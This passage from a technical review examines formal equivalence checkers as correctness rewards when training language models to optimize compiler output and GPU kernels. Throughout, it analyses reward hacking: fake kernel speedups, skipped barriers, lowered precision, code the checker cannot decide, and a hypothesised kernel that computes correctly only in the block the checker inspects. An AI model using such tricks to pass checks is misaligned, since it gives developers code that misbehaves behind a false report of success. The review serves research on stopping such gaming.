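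Imitating the corrected failures raised accuracy, and the number of functions that got faster along with it. Reinforcement learning on correctness raised accuracy further. The speed reward then cut estimated running time by another 12 percentage points without reducing the share of proved programs.

On average, the final model's code was 2.30 times as fast as the unoptimized code, compared with 2.39 times for LLVM's `instcombine` pass. The model beat `instcombine` on 20.1% of functions and lost on 22.6%. One of the functions where it won fills a structure with two zeros and reads them back as a single number. `instcombine` left the memory operations in place, while the model wrote `return 0`. The model also outperformed models more than ten times its size that Fang and colleagues had trained only to imitate `instcombine`.

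The model was weaker at arithmetic. One function always returns -159, and `instcombine` computes that value at compile time, while the model's code uses seven instructions to compute it each time it runs. Fang and colleagues think that training discouraged the model from doing arithmetic it often gets wrong. This fits the reward, which is zero if the model writes a wrong constant but positive if it leaves the calculation to the processor.

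### How far the result goes

LLM-VeriOpt shows that a proof can serve as the correctness signal in reinforcement learning, but not how much reward hacking the proof prevented. Fang and colleagues compared their model with imitation-trained models, Meta's LLM Compiler and `instcombine`, but did not train a second model with tests in place of Alive2. Measuring the effect would require two training runs that differ only in the correctness check, and an attempted proof for every program the test-trained model was rewarded for.

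The researchers had excluded every function for which Alive2 could not verify LLVM's own rewrite, which also made the model's answers easier to check. Only 1.5% of the final model's answers were inconclusive. On ordinary applications, where Alive2 left most function pairs undecided, the reward would have no verdict to use much more often.

Even among the selected functions, 5.4% of the final model's answers changed what the program does. That share is higher than before training, mainly because the model now attempts a real rewrite almost every time. Excluding copies, invalid code and inconclusive answers, about 20% of the untrained model's rewrites were wrong, compared with about 6% of the final model's. But a compiler that miscompiles one function in twenty is too unreliable to use, so the checker has to stay in place after training. Fang and colleagues keep the original code whenever the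 proof fails.

Fang and colleagues calculated these speedups by adding up LLVM's estimated cost for each instruction on an ARM processor, rather than by timing the programs. The estimate has no noise, and a candidate can't lower it by hiding work from a timer. But it counts each instruction once, however often it executes. Suppose a function performs 20 additions in a row, and a candidate does the same work in a loop of five instructions. If each instruction has a cost of 1, the estimate falls from 20 to 5 and the candidate appears four times as fast, although the processor now executes 100 instructions. Alive2 could prove the candidate correct if it unrolled the loop far enough. The researchers say the estimate would fail on transformations such as loop unrolling, but they expect few of these from a model that mostly makes local simplifications.

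STOKE used a similar estimate during its search, then timed the best candidates on a real processor before choosing one. A training run could also time its best candidates this way at intervals.

The 2.30-fold speedup is also measured against a very slow starting point. In Wei and colleagues' collection of programs, switching gcc from its lowest to its highest optimization setting gave an average speedup of 2.65-fold. Their own 1.46-fold speedup is on top of that, so it was harder to achieve than the 2.30-fold one.

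Finally, Alive2 wrongly accepted or rejected a couple of test functions, which Fang and colleagues attribute to its limited handling of loops. They think such errors were rare because neither `instcombine` nor the reward encourages complicated changes to loops. Rewarding a stronger model for actual running time would encourage such changes.

### Multiplying or adding

LLM-VeriOpt rewards lower latency only when the optimized code is proved equivalent to the original. If the rewards for speed and correctness were simply added together, an incorrect program could still be rewarded for being fast.

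In July 2026, Chambon and colleagues measured the difference, using tests to judge correctness. They trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on competitive-programming problems with several different reward functions. During training, a program counted as fast if it ranked in the top 30% of human solutions.

| Reward | Correct programs | Correct and in the faster half of human solutions |
|---|---|---|
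| Correctness only | 46.9% | 20.6% |
| Paid only if correct and fast | 46.2% | 31.3% |
| Paid for being correct, with more for being fast | 47.6% | 29.8% |
| Correctness and speed added together | 35.8% | 25.4% |
| Speed only | 0% | 0% |

Adding the correctness and speed rewards together reduced the number of correct programs by a quarter and produced fewer fast programs than either method of gating the speed reward on correctness. When only speed was rewarded, the model stopped writing correct programs. Replacing the tests with a proof should not change this ranking, because the added and speed-only rewards would still reward speed in programs that fail the correctness check.

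With a gate, most early attempts earn nothing, and GRPO learns nothing from a group of answers that all score the same. In one run by Chambon and colleagues, this was true of 40 to 50% of groups at the start, so they generated more answers per problem. Fang and colleagues trained by imitation first and included the similarity score b, which distinguishes between answers even when all of them are wrong.

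Adding that score to the reward is fairly safe. When a group has no correct answer, GRPO reinforces the wrong program that looks most like LLVM's correct one, which at least moves the model toward correct code. If b measured speed instead, GRPO would reinforce the fastest wrong program.

Partial credit for passing some tests is less obviously useful. Wei and colleagues tried a reward that gave −1 to code that didn't compile, the fraction of tests passed to code that failed some, and extra for speed to code that passed them all. The average speedup was 1.38, compared with 1.46 for the all-or-nothing reward.

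### When the checker has no answer

LLM-VeriOpt gives no reward when Alive2 can't complete a proof, the same as for a wrong program. This choice hardly matters when only 1.5% of answers fall in this category, but it would matter a great deal at the rate seen in Alive2's trial on real applications, where 24% of function pairs ran out of time or memory.

If the reward is the speedup when the checker finds a proof and 0 otherwise, it favours rewrites that are easy to prove. A correct rewrite that triples the speed, but that the checker can prove only 30% of the time, gets an average reward of 0.9. A more conservative rewrite that runs 1.2 times as fast, and that the checker can always prove, gets 1.2.

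Even a small reward for inconclusive results gives a model an incentive to write code that the checker can neither verify nor refute. A candidate could hide a shortcut behind a condition that Alive2 can't settle, such as whether (x / y) × y exceeds x. At 1% of the usual rate, the ReLU shortcut's apparent 374-fold speedup would still receive a reward of 3.74, more than a legitimate kernel that doubles the speed.

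Inconclusive candidates can also be left out of the group before computing the average. Suppose eight of 16 candidates are proved equivalent, with a speedup of 1.5 each, and the other eight are inconclusive. If the inconclusive ones score 0, GRPO gives them an advantage of −1 and the proved ones +1, so training pushes the model away from everything the checker can't handle. If they're left out, the remaining eight have equal rewards, so their advantages are 0 and they don't change the model. This avoids both penalizing correct programs that are hard to prove and rewarding hacks. However, it discards half of the group, and the model never learns to write code that the checker can handle, although Fang and colleagues regard learning this as a goal in itself.

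When the checker can't decide a case, falling back on a weaker judge makes reward hacking possible again. Ye and colleagues cite T-LLM, which combines a bounded checker for C programs with a language model's judgment and has a reported false-acceptance rate of 33.8%. A second, slower prover is a safer fallback. Trivet, the Lean-based tool from Liao and colleagues, could handle the undecided cases in the kinds of code it supports.

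Zero seems the right default reward for an inconclusive result, since it avoids rewarding unproven code. Developers then need to track the share of inconclusive results during training. If that share and the reward both rise, the model may be finding better optimizations that are harder to prove. If the share falls while speedups stall, the model has probably learned to make only changes that are easy to prove.

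### What to do with a failed proof

A counterexample contains more information than a reward of zero. STOKE turns it into a test, and the same method works in reinforcement learning, where the model attempts the same task many times. Each task can keep a growing list of counterexamples, and candidates that fail on any of them never reach the checker. Showing the model the list would do little harm. With tests alone, the model could write code that is correct only on the listed inputs, but here the code earns a reward only if the checker proves it equivalent to the original.

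The model can also receive the failure as text. Singh, Feng and Saha (2026) did this without reinforcement learning in *Verified Learning for Compiler Optimization*. They trained a model to imitate Wyvern, an optimizer that delays computing a function's arguments until the function needs them. Alive2 checks each function the trained model rewrites, and if the check fails, the model receives the error message and tries again. No accepted rewrite changed a program's behaviour, but the training did not reward speed, and only 9.8% of the benchmark programs ran at least as fast as Wyvern's versions.

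Whether models make good use of such messages is uncertain. Mukherjee and Regehr saw no benefit from sending counterexamples back to an already trained model. Fang and colleagues found the messages valuable as training material, but their ablation doesn't separate the effect of the messages from that of the corrected answers that came with them, and the answers may account for most of the benefit.

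If every attempt fails, the system can keep the original program, so a wrong answer doesn't slow the program down. The reward should reflect this. Suppose a rewrite has a 30% chance of being correct and would be three times as fast. If the reward equals the speedup, with 0 for failure, the average reward is 0.9 for attempting the rewrite and 1 for copying the input, so the model should copy. With the fallback, however, failure leaves the program at its original speed, so the average speedup from attempting the rewrite is 0.3 × 3 + 0.7 × 1 = 1.6. LLM-VeriOpt's latency reward accounts for this by giving 0 for both failures and copies, so an attempt can't score lower than a copy.

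Fallbacks can make reported speedups hard to interpret. In Wei and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-5 averaged a speedup of 1.13 even though it passed the tests on only 6% of programs, because each failure counted as a speedup of 1.

### Circuits and other proof-based rewards

Equivalence checking is well suited to circuits because their registers hold a fixed number of bits and they have no loops of unlimited length. *NotSoTiny* (2025), a benchmark for models that write circuit descriptions in the language Verilog, uses the open-source tool Yosys to connect the model's circuit and the reference circuit to the same inputs. A solver then looks for an input on which their outputs differ. For circuits with memory, the tool uses a form of induction over successive clock cycles.

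Even so, much of the recent reinforcement learning for circuits relies on simulated tests. *QiMeng-CodeV-R1* (2025) refers to checking equivalence with a reference circuit, but does this by generating test inputs. *ChipSeek* (2025) rewards a model for circuits that pass simulation and score well on power, speed and area. *VERIRL* (2025) replaces tests with a second neural network that estimates whether the circuit is correct, which the model being trained could learn to exploit. *Pareto-Optimal RTL Code Generation via Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2026) includes a comparison model whose reward adds a score for passing simulation to one for power, speed and area. This kind of sum did badly in the software experiments. *Alpha-RTL* (2026) updates the model separately for each circuit to be improved, using a verifier and physical measurements.

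Some systems use formal checks without updating the model's weights. *ARES* (2026) has Claude Opus 4.6 improve circuits and tests each version on 10,000 random inputs. Because random inputs can't exercise every part of a circuit, it also requires a proof of equivalence from a commercial tool. *FormalRTL* (2026) passes counterexamples to agents that debug the circuit, and reports a shortage of maintained open-source tools for comparing C programs with circuits. Formal proof and training each work in this field, so combining them looks like an obvious next experiment.

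Other researchers have trained models on a verifier's verdict in languages designed for proofs, where the task is to verify programs rather than speed them up. *Re:Form* (2025) uses GRPO to train a model to write specifications for programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. The model gets one reward if the specification compiles and another if the verifier finds it consistent with the program. A specification that constrains almost nothing can earn both, much as a copied input passes Alive2. *Re:Form* adds a third reward based on the logical relation between specifications, in which one may cover only part of what another allows.

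*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) gives partial credit for code that builds but fails verification. The average reward rose during training, though there were signs of over-optimization in the later stages. The study cautions that a rising reward may mean the model is getting better at passing steps of the verification process, not that it is producing more verified programs, so it also checked for degenerate strategies that collect the partial credit. Such strategies are possible even with a sound verifier, because the partial credit goes to code that the verifier has rejected.

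## Equivalence checking for GPU kernels

Alive2 and the training runs built on it handle single-threaded code. Most documented cases of models gaming speed rewards involve GPU kernels, in which thousands of threads run at the same time, mostly on floating-point numbers. Their operations can interleave in an enormous number of ways, and a proof has to cover all of them. Most useful optimizations also change the output slightly, so the original and optimized programs are rarely strictly equal.

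### Threads that get in each other's way

A GPU splits a kernel's work among *thread blocks*, each of which usually computes one tile of the output. A block has up to 1,024 threads, which the hardware runs in groups of 32 called warps. The threads of a block exchange intermediate results through shared memory.

Suppose four threads compute the softmax of four numbers. Thread i computes the exponential of its own number and stores it in position i of a shared array. Every thread then adds up the array and divides its own entry by the sum. Between these two steps the kernel needs a *barrier*, an instruction at which each thread waits until all the others have reached it. Without it, thread 0 may add up the array before thread 1 has stored its exponential. This is a *data race*, in which two threads access the same memory location, at least one of them writes to it, and nothing determines which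 goes first.

Races are hard to find by testing because they depend on timing. Two threads with ten instructions each can interleave in 184,756 ways, and each test run tries only one, often the same one. *LARK* (Zhang, Nie and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a matrix multiplication of about 300 lines that lacks one barrier. On a given GPU, the threads may always finish reading a piece of shared memory before any of them overwrites it, so the kernel can pass every test even though Nvidia's rules don't guarantee that order.

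Even experts have made the mistake of relying on the threads of a warp to move in lockstep. The last three versions in a widely cited Nvidia tutorial on summing arrays do this, and Nvidia later stopped guaranteeing that behavior.

Barriers take time because threads have to wait at them. A speed reward therefore favours a kernel that leaves one out, as long as the tests don't expose the resulting data race.

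Proving that a kernel has no races is easier than proving that it computes the correct result. *ProofWright* (2025) uses language models to operate existing verification tools. It showed that 74% of the kernels a model wrote for KernelBench's single-operation tasks were free of races and memory errors, but it could prove equivalence only for some of the kernels that process each number separately.

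### Why exact equality is too strict

KernelBench's rejection of a correct matrix-vector kernel showed that a floating-point sum depends on the order of the additions. When large numbers cancel, the order can decide the whole answer. In the 32-bit format,

$$(10^8 + (-10^8)) + 1 = 1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad 10^8 + ((-10^8) + 1) = 0$$

On the right, rounding removes the 1 before the two large numbers cancel.

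Parallelizing a sum requires changing the order of the additions. A single thread adds 128 numbers in 127 consecutive steps. If 64 threads each add one pair, 32 threads then add pairs of those results, and so on, the sum is ready after seven rounds. The two versions round at different points, so their results usually differ in the last digits. A checker that required bit-identical results would reject most of the rewrites that training is meant to encourage.

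Equivalence checkers usually treat both kernels as if they computed with real numbers, which have unlimited precision. There is then no rounding, and the order in which a kernel adds numbers doesn't affect the result. Optimizing compilers for machine learning already make the same assumption when they rearrange arithmetic.

### Running a kernel on symbols

*Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels*, by Benjamin Driscoll, Kshitij Dubey and colleagues, presents Volta, a checker that uses this model. Volta works on PTX, the lowest-level language that Nvidia documents for its GPUs. Kernels in CUDA and several other languages compile to PTX, so Volta needs no information about how they were written or optimized.

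Volta runs each kernel on symbols instead of numbers, so every result is an expression in the inputs, as in Alive2. It runs thread 0 until that thread reaches a barrier, then thread 1, and so on. It records which threads have read or written each memory location since they last synchronized. If one thread writes to a location that another has used since then, Volta reports a race. If every thread is waiting and no barrier can open, it reports a deadlock.

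When all threads have finished, each element of the output holds a formula in the input symbols. Volta computes these formulas for both kernels and then has to decide whether the formulas in each pair are equal.

Volta tries only one order of the threads, which is enough if there is no race. In that case, any two neighbouring steps by different threads use different memory locations or both only read, so swapping them changes nothing. A series of such swaps can turn any order that respects the barriers into any other, so all these orders end with the same formulas. Driscoll and colleagues proved this property, called *confluence*, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Agda. They also proved that every race Volta reports can occur under some order of the threads.

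The argument holds only if the memory locations a thread uses and the branches it takes don't depend on the input data. Otherwise a kernel could have races on one input but not on another.

### Plain and online softmax

For two inputs a and b, the first output of the plain softmax is

$$y = \frac{e^a}{e^a + e^b}$$

FlashAttention, a fast way to compute the attention step in language models, uses an *online* softmax that reads the inputs one at a time. It keeps the largest value so far and a running denominator d. After reading a, the maximum is a and d is e^(a−a), or 1. After reading b, the maximum is M = max(a, b). The kernel rescales the old denominator to the new maximum and adds the new term:

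$$d = 1 \cdot e^{a-M} + e^{b-M}, \qquad y = \frac{e^{a-M}}{e^{a-M} + e^{b-M}}$$

Multiplying the top and bottom of the last fraction by e^M gives the plain formula. For a = 1 and b = 3, both versions give about 0.119. If a third input c arrives and raises the maximum to N, the rescaling makes M cancel:

$$(e^{a-M} + e^{b-M})\,e^{M-N} + e^{c-N} = e^{a-N} + e^{b-N} + e^{c-N}$$

Volta finds such equalities mechanically. For two inputs, it can cross-multiply the two fractions, subtract, and multiply everything out:

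$$e^{a}(e^{a-M} + e^{b-M}) - e^{a-M}(e^{a} + e^{b}) = e^{2a-M} + e^{a+b-M} - e^{2a-M} - e^{a+b-M} = 0$$

If every term cancels, the formulas are equal. It is less obvious that they are different if some terms remain, because the leftovers might still add up to zero for every input. Driscoll and colleagues proved that this can't happen for sums of polynomials multiplied by exponentials of polynomials. Suppose that

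$$p(x)\,e^{x} + q(x)\,e^{2x} = 0 \quad \text{for every } x$$

Dividing by e^(2x) gives p(x)e^(−x) + q(x) = 0. As x grows, the first term approaches zero, so q(x) must too. The only polynomial that does this is the zero polynomial, so q is zero, and then p must be zero as well. The general proof removes the fastest-growing exponential in this way until none is left.

Volta is therefore both sound and complete for formulas of this kind. The theorem doesn't cover maxima or nested exponentials. Volta simplifies the common patterns, such as the maximum in softmax, but it may fail to prove an equality like max(a, b) + min(a, b) = a + b, and would then reject a correct kernel.

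### What Volta has proved

The evaluation covers kernels optimized by people, compilers and language models. Volta runs on a single processor core, and the times below include executing the kernels symbolically and comparing the formulas.

| Kernels | Number | Result | Time for each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of 128 numbers, from Nvidia's tutorial | 7 | 4 proved, 3 rejected for data races | Under 0.01 seconds |
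| Matrix multiplications from a popular tutorial | 7 | All proved | 121 to 135 seconds |
| Optimized attention, including FlashAttention | 3 | All proved | About 160 seconds |
| Convolution written by a language model | 1 | Proved | 46 seconds |
| Matrix multiplications written by Claude Code | 3 | All proved | 42 to 53 seconds |

The three rejected kernels are the ones that rely on threads running in lockstep. The fastest matrix multiplication in the second row reaches 95% of the speed of Nvidia's library, so Volta can handle code that experts have tuned heavily. The convolution, which a language model produced in 13 rounds of optimization, is 1.8 times as fast as PyTorch's.

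While checking kernels written by language models, the team found code that reads past the end of an array in shared memory. On the GPUs they tried, these reads return zeros that the program never uses, so tests pass. Nvidia's error-checking tool can miss the problem, but Volta raises an error. A shared-memory overrun also caused the false 104-fold speedup that Wafer described.

Driscoll and colleagues also gave the formulas to Z3, a general-purpose SMT solver. Z3 succeeded on all 18 kernels without exponentials. On attention, it succeeded only where the two formulas were already identical after the symbolic run. For the three optimized kernels in the table, it stopped without an answer after three seconds on a single output element. When they added the rule that e^x · e^y = e^(x+y), it ran for more than five minutes and still stopped without an answer. Volta took about six seconds for the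 first element and typically less than a tenth of a second for each one after that, because neighbouring elements share most of their terms.

A simpler checker can still be useful. Taneja, St. John and Serrino (2026), in *Tensor Algebra Equivalence Checker*, translate PyTorch and Triton programs without loops into formulas for Z3. They proved 16 optimized KernelBench kernels equivalent to the originals and found bugs in two others that had passed numerical tests. One bug was a constant with too few digits, which caused an error about a hundredth the size of a typical tolerance. The checker caught it because it compares programs over the real numbers, without a tolerance.

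### Kernels that Volta can't check

Volta requires all sizes, including the number of threads, to be specified in advance because it unrolls every loop completely. A proof for matrices of size 4,096 doesn't cover size 4,095. This limitation matters less because fast kernels are often specialized for one size, and KernelBench fixes the size of each task.

Volta also stops with an error if a kernel's branches or memory addresses depend on the data. That rules out sorting and top-k selection (finding the k largest numbers), which many language models use to select which of their parts process a word. But it also blocks a family of shortcuts. A kernel that inspects its input to recognize a test has to branch on the data, so Volta would reject it. Volta would also reject GPT-5.5's running-product kernel, which stopped when the product reached zero. A kernel that copied its input instead of computing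 ReLU would also fail, but because its formula is x rather than max(x, 0).

Volta doesn't support square roots, which most normalization layers need, because they are defined only for some inputs and Volta can't track such conditions. It also doesn't handle instructions that copy data in the background, or optimizations that change the number of blocks that share the work.

Volta compares one block of the reference kernel with the corresponding block of the candidate, and the evaluation did this only for block 0. In the matrix multiplications from the tutorial, each of the 4,096 blocks computes a 64 × 64 tile of a 4,096 × 4,096 output. Each proof therefore covers one block, and applying the result to the whole kernel requires assuming that the others behave the same way. Driscoll and colleagues note that the other blocks are easy to check in parallel, but that this might take too much compute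 for large models.

The assumption that other blocks behave like block 0 is reasonable for kernels written by people, who have no reason to treat block 0 differently, but a model rewarded for passing this check would have one. A kernel may branch on its block number, because the number is fixed before the run, so it could compute ReLU properly in block 0 and copy the input everywhere else. It would pass both the proof for block 0 and KernelBench's usual test, whose inputs are never negative. This exploit is inferred from the tool's design and is not a reported case.

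If a checker tested ten blocks at random, a candidate that cheats in half of its blocks would pass only about once in a thousand attempts.

### What the real-number model hides

Volta ignores conversions between number formats, so a candidate that computes in 16 bits where the task uses 32 has the same formula as the reference program. Volta therefore cannot detect lower precision, which was the most common reason for flagging a submission in Nvidia's tally of gamed kernels.

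Training against such a checker would, again by inference, push a model toward the narrowest format the checker accepts. Some 4-bit formats can represent only eight magnitudes, from 0 to 6, apart from a scale factor shared by a group of numbers. If a checker applied Volta's rule to these formats too, a kernel that converted every number to 4 bits would still count as equivalent. Since the proof would not limit the error, some other part of the reward has to.

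A proof over the real numbers also does not detect overflow. The largest number in the 32-bit floating-point format is about 3.4 × 10³⁸, and e^100 is about 2.7 × 10⁴³. Given two inputs of 100, the plain softmax divides infinity by infinity and returns "not a number", while the online version, which subtracts the maximum, correctly returns 0.5. FlashAttention tracks the maximum partly for this reason. The two versions are equal over the real numbers, so if the reference program subtracts the maximum, a candidate can skip that step, run faster and still pass the proof. Tests with inputs between 0 and 1 would not expose the problem.

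LARK, which has language models write its proofs in Lean, also uses exact real numbers, so its proofs don't cover rounding or overflow. Zhang, Nie and colleagues report a separate numerical test alongside each theorem. LARK verified nine of ten kernels adapted from widely used open-source projects. It rejected the tenth, a softmax, because one thread reads a value that another may be overwriting. This race is harmless because the kernel discards the value, but the researchers prefer to reject a few harmless races rather than risk accepting a harmful one.

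### Random tests in a finite field

*Mirage* (2024) presents a program that searches for faster ways to compute parts of neural networks. It has to check many candidates quickly, so it runs the original and each candidate on random integers modulo a prime p (keeping only the remainder after division by p) instead of floating-point numbers. These remainders form a *finite field*, in which addition, subtraction, multiplication and division follow the usual rules and nothing is rounded.

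Suppose the reference computes (x + y)² and a candidate computes x² + y². With x = 3 and y = 5, the reference gives 64 and the candidate gives 34. These are 1 and 6 modulo 7, so this one test exposes the error. The programs differ by 2xy, so they agree modulo 7 only if x or y is 0, which is true for 13 of the 49 possible pairs, or 27%.

A classical result called the Schwartz–Zippel lemma guarantees that the share is never much larger. If f is a polynomial of degree d that isn't identically zero, and r is a random input, then

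$$\Pr[f(r) = 0] \le \frac{d}{p}$$

Here f is the difference between the two programs. For this example, the bound is 2/7, or 29%. With p = 227 it falls below 1%, and two independent tests with that prime both miss the error less than once in 10,000 attempts.

Ordinary random tests can miss an error, since a program may be wrong on only one input in a billion. But an incorrect program that only adds and multiplies gives wrong answers on almost all inputs from a field of p elements, if the degree of its formula is small compared with p.

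Neural networks also use division and exponentials. Every number except 0 has an inverse modulo p, so division is easy. For exponentials, Mirage keeps two versions of each number, one modulo p and one modulo a second prime q that divides p − 1. It replaces e^x with ω^x, where ω is a number whose q-th power is 1 modulo p. This preserves the rule that multiplying exponentials adds their exponents.

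With p = 7 and q = 3, ω can be 2, because 2³ = 8, which is 1 modulo 7. For the inputs 1 and 2, the plain softmax computes its first output as 2¹ / (2¹ + 2²), or 2/6. Dividing by 6 modulo 7 is the same as multiplying by 6, because 6 × 6 = 36, which is 1 modulo 7. The output is therefore 2 × 6 = 12, which is 5 modulo 7. A candidate that first subtracts 1 from both inputs computes 1/3 from 2⁰ / (2⁰ + 2¹), which is also 5, because 3 × 5 = 15 is 1 modulo 7.

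The result of an exponential is known only modulo p, so it can't be used as the exponent of another exponential. Mirage therefore allows at most one exponential on any path from an input to an output.

Exponentials also weaken the guarantee. If the difference between the two programs contains k distinct exponential terms, a single test accepts a wrong program with a probability of at most about

$$1 - \frac{1}{k}$$

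For k = 100, the bound is 99%, which is close to no guarantee. Reducing it to one in a million takes on the order of k · ln(1,000,000) tests, or about 1,400. The theorem also requires d·k⁴ to be smaller than q.

Mirage's actual settings are far from this. It uses p = 227 and q = 113, so that the numbers fit into 16 bits, and runs one random test on each candidate. With q = 113, the theorem covers at most three exponential terms, because 4⁴ is 256, which exceeds q. Mirage's developers acknowledge that wrong programs might pass, though they observed none, and planned to add a rigorous check of the program finally selected. Comparing every output element helps catch wrong programs, since most mistakes affect many elements.

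The gap may matter less for training than it seems. A wrong candidate that passes by luck will probably fail the next time, with new random numbers, so the model can't learn to rely on it. The model can learn to exploit a fixed blind spot, such as Volta's treatment of number formats, because the same error earns the same reward every time.

Mirage's method is more limited than Volta's in other respects. It doesn't cover ReLU, for which the developers built a separate checker that relies on hand-written rules for each operation. It also checks Mirage's own description of a computation, before Mirage generates CUDA code from it. A kernel that a language model writes directly in CUDA would first need a translation into that form, and someone would have to check the translation. Equality in a finite field establishes only that two formulas agree, so Mirage's method, like Volta's, can't detect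 lower precision or overflow.

### Proving something about rounding

In *Proving LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Correct and Safe*, Browne, Lee and Salvi (2026) require a candidate kernel to match the reference exactly in 32-bit floating point, so the order of a sum is part of the specification. They treat exponentials as uninterpreted functions, which means the candidate must apply the same function to the same argument as the reference. Of the seven GPU kernel verification systems they compare, only theirs reasons directly about floating-point numbers.

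The checker is very strict. It rejected a candidate that implemented ReLU by replacing numbers below zero with zero. That is correct for real numbers, but floating-point negative zero isn't below zero, so the candidate returned -0 where the reference returned +0. The checker also rejected a kernel that used Nvidia's faster, approximate exponential. In a test on 30 KernelBench tasks, Claude Opus 5 still wrote a provably equivalent kernel for every one. However, the proofs apply to a sequential translation of each kernel, and a second tool confirmed thread safety for only 23. Browne and colleagues also weren't trying to make the kernels fast. If a speed reward used their rule, kernels couldn't add numbers in parallel unless the reference already did so in the same order.

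A proof that the candidate's error stays below some limit would be a better match for optimization. The difficulty is finding a limit that is both safe and small. For a sum of n numbers, the standard worst-case bound is roughly

$$|\text{error}| \le n\,u \sum_i |x_i|$$

where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding, or 2⁻²⁴ in the 32-bit format. Rounding errors go in both directions, however, and mostly cancel. If each error is zero on average, the bound shrinks to about

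$$|\text{error}| \le \lambda \sqrt{n}\,u \sum_i |x_i|$$

except with a small probability that depends on the safety factor λ.

The two bounds differ widely on KernelBench's matrix-vector task, where the correct textbook kernel was off by up to 53.5. For the task's sums of about a million products, the worst-case bound allows an error of about 16,000, or 6% of the result, while the second bound, with λ = 7, allows about 110. A checker that used the worst-case bound would never reject a correct kernel, but it would also accept kernels that had been made much less accurate on purpose. Driscoll and colleagues consider worst-case bounds uninformative for reordered sums, because contrived inputs make them huge.

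Rigorous tools do exist for smaller programs. *Satire* (2025) computes guaranteed bounds for programs that mix several precisions, provided they have no loops.

The most practical method so far for whole kernels checks them on test inputs rather than on every possible input. *Beyond atol and rtol* (Shi, 2026) describes numoracle, which calculates a separate error limit for each output element on each test input. The tester writes a reference program and a *precision plan*, which sets the format of every stored value and running total but allows additions in any order. A kernel that rounds to 16 bits where the plan requires 32 will usually exceed the limit.

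Working out these limits takes care, because rounding errors don't always cancel. Suppose a program rounds 1 + 3/512 to the 16-bit format bfloat16, which changes it by 1/512, and then adds up 4,096 copies of the result. Every copy has the same error, so the total is off by exactly 8. A calculation that treated the 4,096 errors as independent would allow an error of only 1.42 and reject a correct kernel. Numoracle tracks which errors have a common origin and allows 17.1.

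Shi tested Numoracle on 13 operations from three widely used libraries. It raised no false alarms in 33,960 runs of correct kernels on each of two GPUs, and it caught 116 of 124 kernels with planted faults, many of which lowered precision. Four sets of fixed tolerances each caught between 59 and 83 of the 124. Developers also tend to loosen such tolerances over time. Shi estimates that the histories of 11 kernel libraries contain about 2.5 changes that loosened a tolerance for each one that tightened it.

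The tighter limit depends on the assumption that rounding errors average out, which fails on inputs such as a matrix of identical values. A stricter mode drops the assumption but has wider limits, and in one experiment it missed a real bug that the default mode caught.

Numoracle and Volta are partly complementary. A proof over the real numbers can establish that the formula is right for every input, so numerical tests can focus on rounding. But the choice of test inputs still matters. A softmax that doesn't subtract the maximum has the right formula and rounds well on small numbers, so it would pass both checks unless the tests included an input large enough to overflow.

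## Verified compilers and languages that require proofs

Alive2 and Volta compare two finished programs, but they often can't determine whether the programs are equivalent when the rewrite is complicated. Developers can also address correctness earlier by using a compiler already proved correct, letting the model choose only among steps that preserve a program's meaning, or requiring the model to write a proof along with its code.

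### The theorem behind a verified compiler

A verified compiler comes with a single proof that covers every program it accepts. The best-known example is CompCert, which compiles C. Leroy, in *Formal verification of a realistic compiler*, describes using Coq, a proof assistant since renamed Rocq, both to program the compiler and to prove it correct. The theorem, as CompCert's *Context and motivations* gives it, concerns any source program S that the compiler turns into a program C without reporting an error. The observable behaviour of C is then one of the possible observable behaviours of S:

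$$\text{compile}(S) = C \;\Rightarrow\; \text{behaviours}(C) \subseteq \text{behaviours}(S)$$

Observable behaviour covers the program's input and output and whether it ever stops. It doesn't include running time, so the compiler can optimize.

A source program can have several possible behaviours because the C language leaves some choices open, such as which function runs first in `f() + g()`. If f prints "a" and g prints "b", the compiled program may print "ab" or "ba", but not "aa". The CompCert manual words the theorem slightly differently, saying that the compiled program's behaviour "improves on" an allowed one. Much like Alive2's definition of refinement, this wording covers source programs with undefined behaviour, where the compiled program may do something more sensible than fail.

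The theorem also allows the compiler to reject a program, so it doesn't by itself guarantee that the compiler is useful. In the version that CompCert's developers describe there, the proof starts after parsing and ends at assembly language, before assembling and linking. CakeML, a compiler for a functional language in the ML family, is verified from source text to machine code.

Suppose a model rewrites C programs for speed and CompCert compiles its answers. CompCert's correctness theorem relates the resulting assembly to the model's C code, but not to the reference program. If the model writes the ReLU shortcut in C, the compiled assembly will also return -1 for an input of -1.

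A verified compiler is useful even when the model's source code has been proved equivalent to the reference, because an ordinary compiler can turn correct source code into a program that behaves differently. *Proving the Wrong Program* (2026) examines this problem in Rust, whose compiler relies on LLVM. According to the paper, bugs that produce wrong code are more dangerous than compiler crashes, since the program compiles without errors and misbehaves only when it runs. *Interleaving Large Language Models for Compiler Testing* (2025) gives an example from `instcombine`, the LLVM pass that LLM-VeriOpt's model learned to imitate. An invalid simplification in that pass causes the compiled program to return 143 instead of 0.

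A model trained for speed could in principle learn to write source code that triggers a compiler bug, if the miscompiled program runs faster. A checker that compares only source programs would accept that code. Compiling with CompCert would prevent this, and so would checking the compiled code instead of the source.

### Choosing the order of compiler passes

A correct compiler prevents the model from producing wrong programs if the model can't edit the program and only chooses how the compiler optimizes it. LLVM optimizes in passes, and their order matters because one pass can create or destroy an opportunity for another. If every pass preserves the program's meaning, so does any sequence of passes, and the reward can then depend on speed alone.

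*CompilerGym* (Cummins, Wasti et al., 2021) turns this choice into a reinforcement learning environment. At each step, the agent picks one of 124 LLVM passes, and its reward is the resulting reduction in instruction count, file size or running time. There are about 10⁹⁴ sequences of 45 passes. One agent trained on randomly generated programs made other random programs 1.245 times smaller than LLVM's own size-reducing setting did. On most collections of real programs, its output was larger than LLVM's.

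Language models have since done better. Pan, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Compiler-R1*, trained models of up to 7 billion parameters to choose among the same number of passes. The model receives 56 statistics about the program instead of its text, proposes a sequence, and can call a tool to measure the result. Its reward is

$$R = w_f R_{\text{format}} + w_a\,\alpha\,\frac{N_{\text{before}} - N_{\text{after}}}{N_{\text{before}}}$$

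where N is the number of instructions and the other symbols are weights and a bonus for following the required format. The largest model's programs had 8.46% fewer instructions on average than those from LLVM's size-reducing setting.

The formula has no term for correctness. That would be safe if all 124 passes were correct, but LLVM's passes have bugs. Suppose a good sequence reduces a program from 1,000 instructions to 600, which scores 0.40. A sequence that triggers a bug and deletes another 200 needed instructions scores 0.60, so training would favour it.

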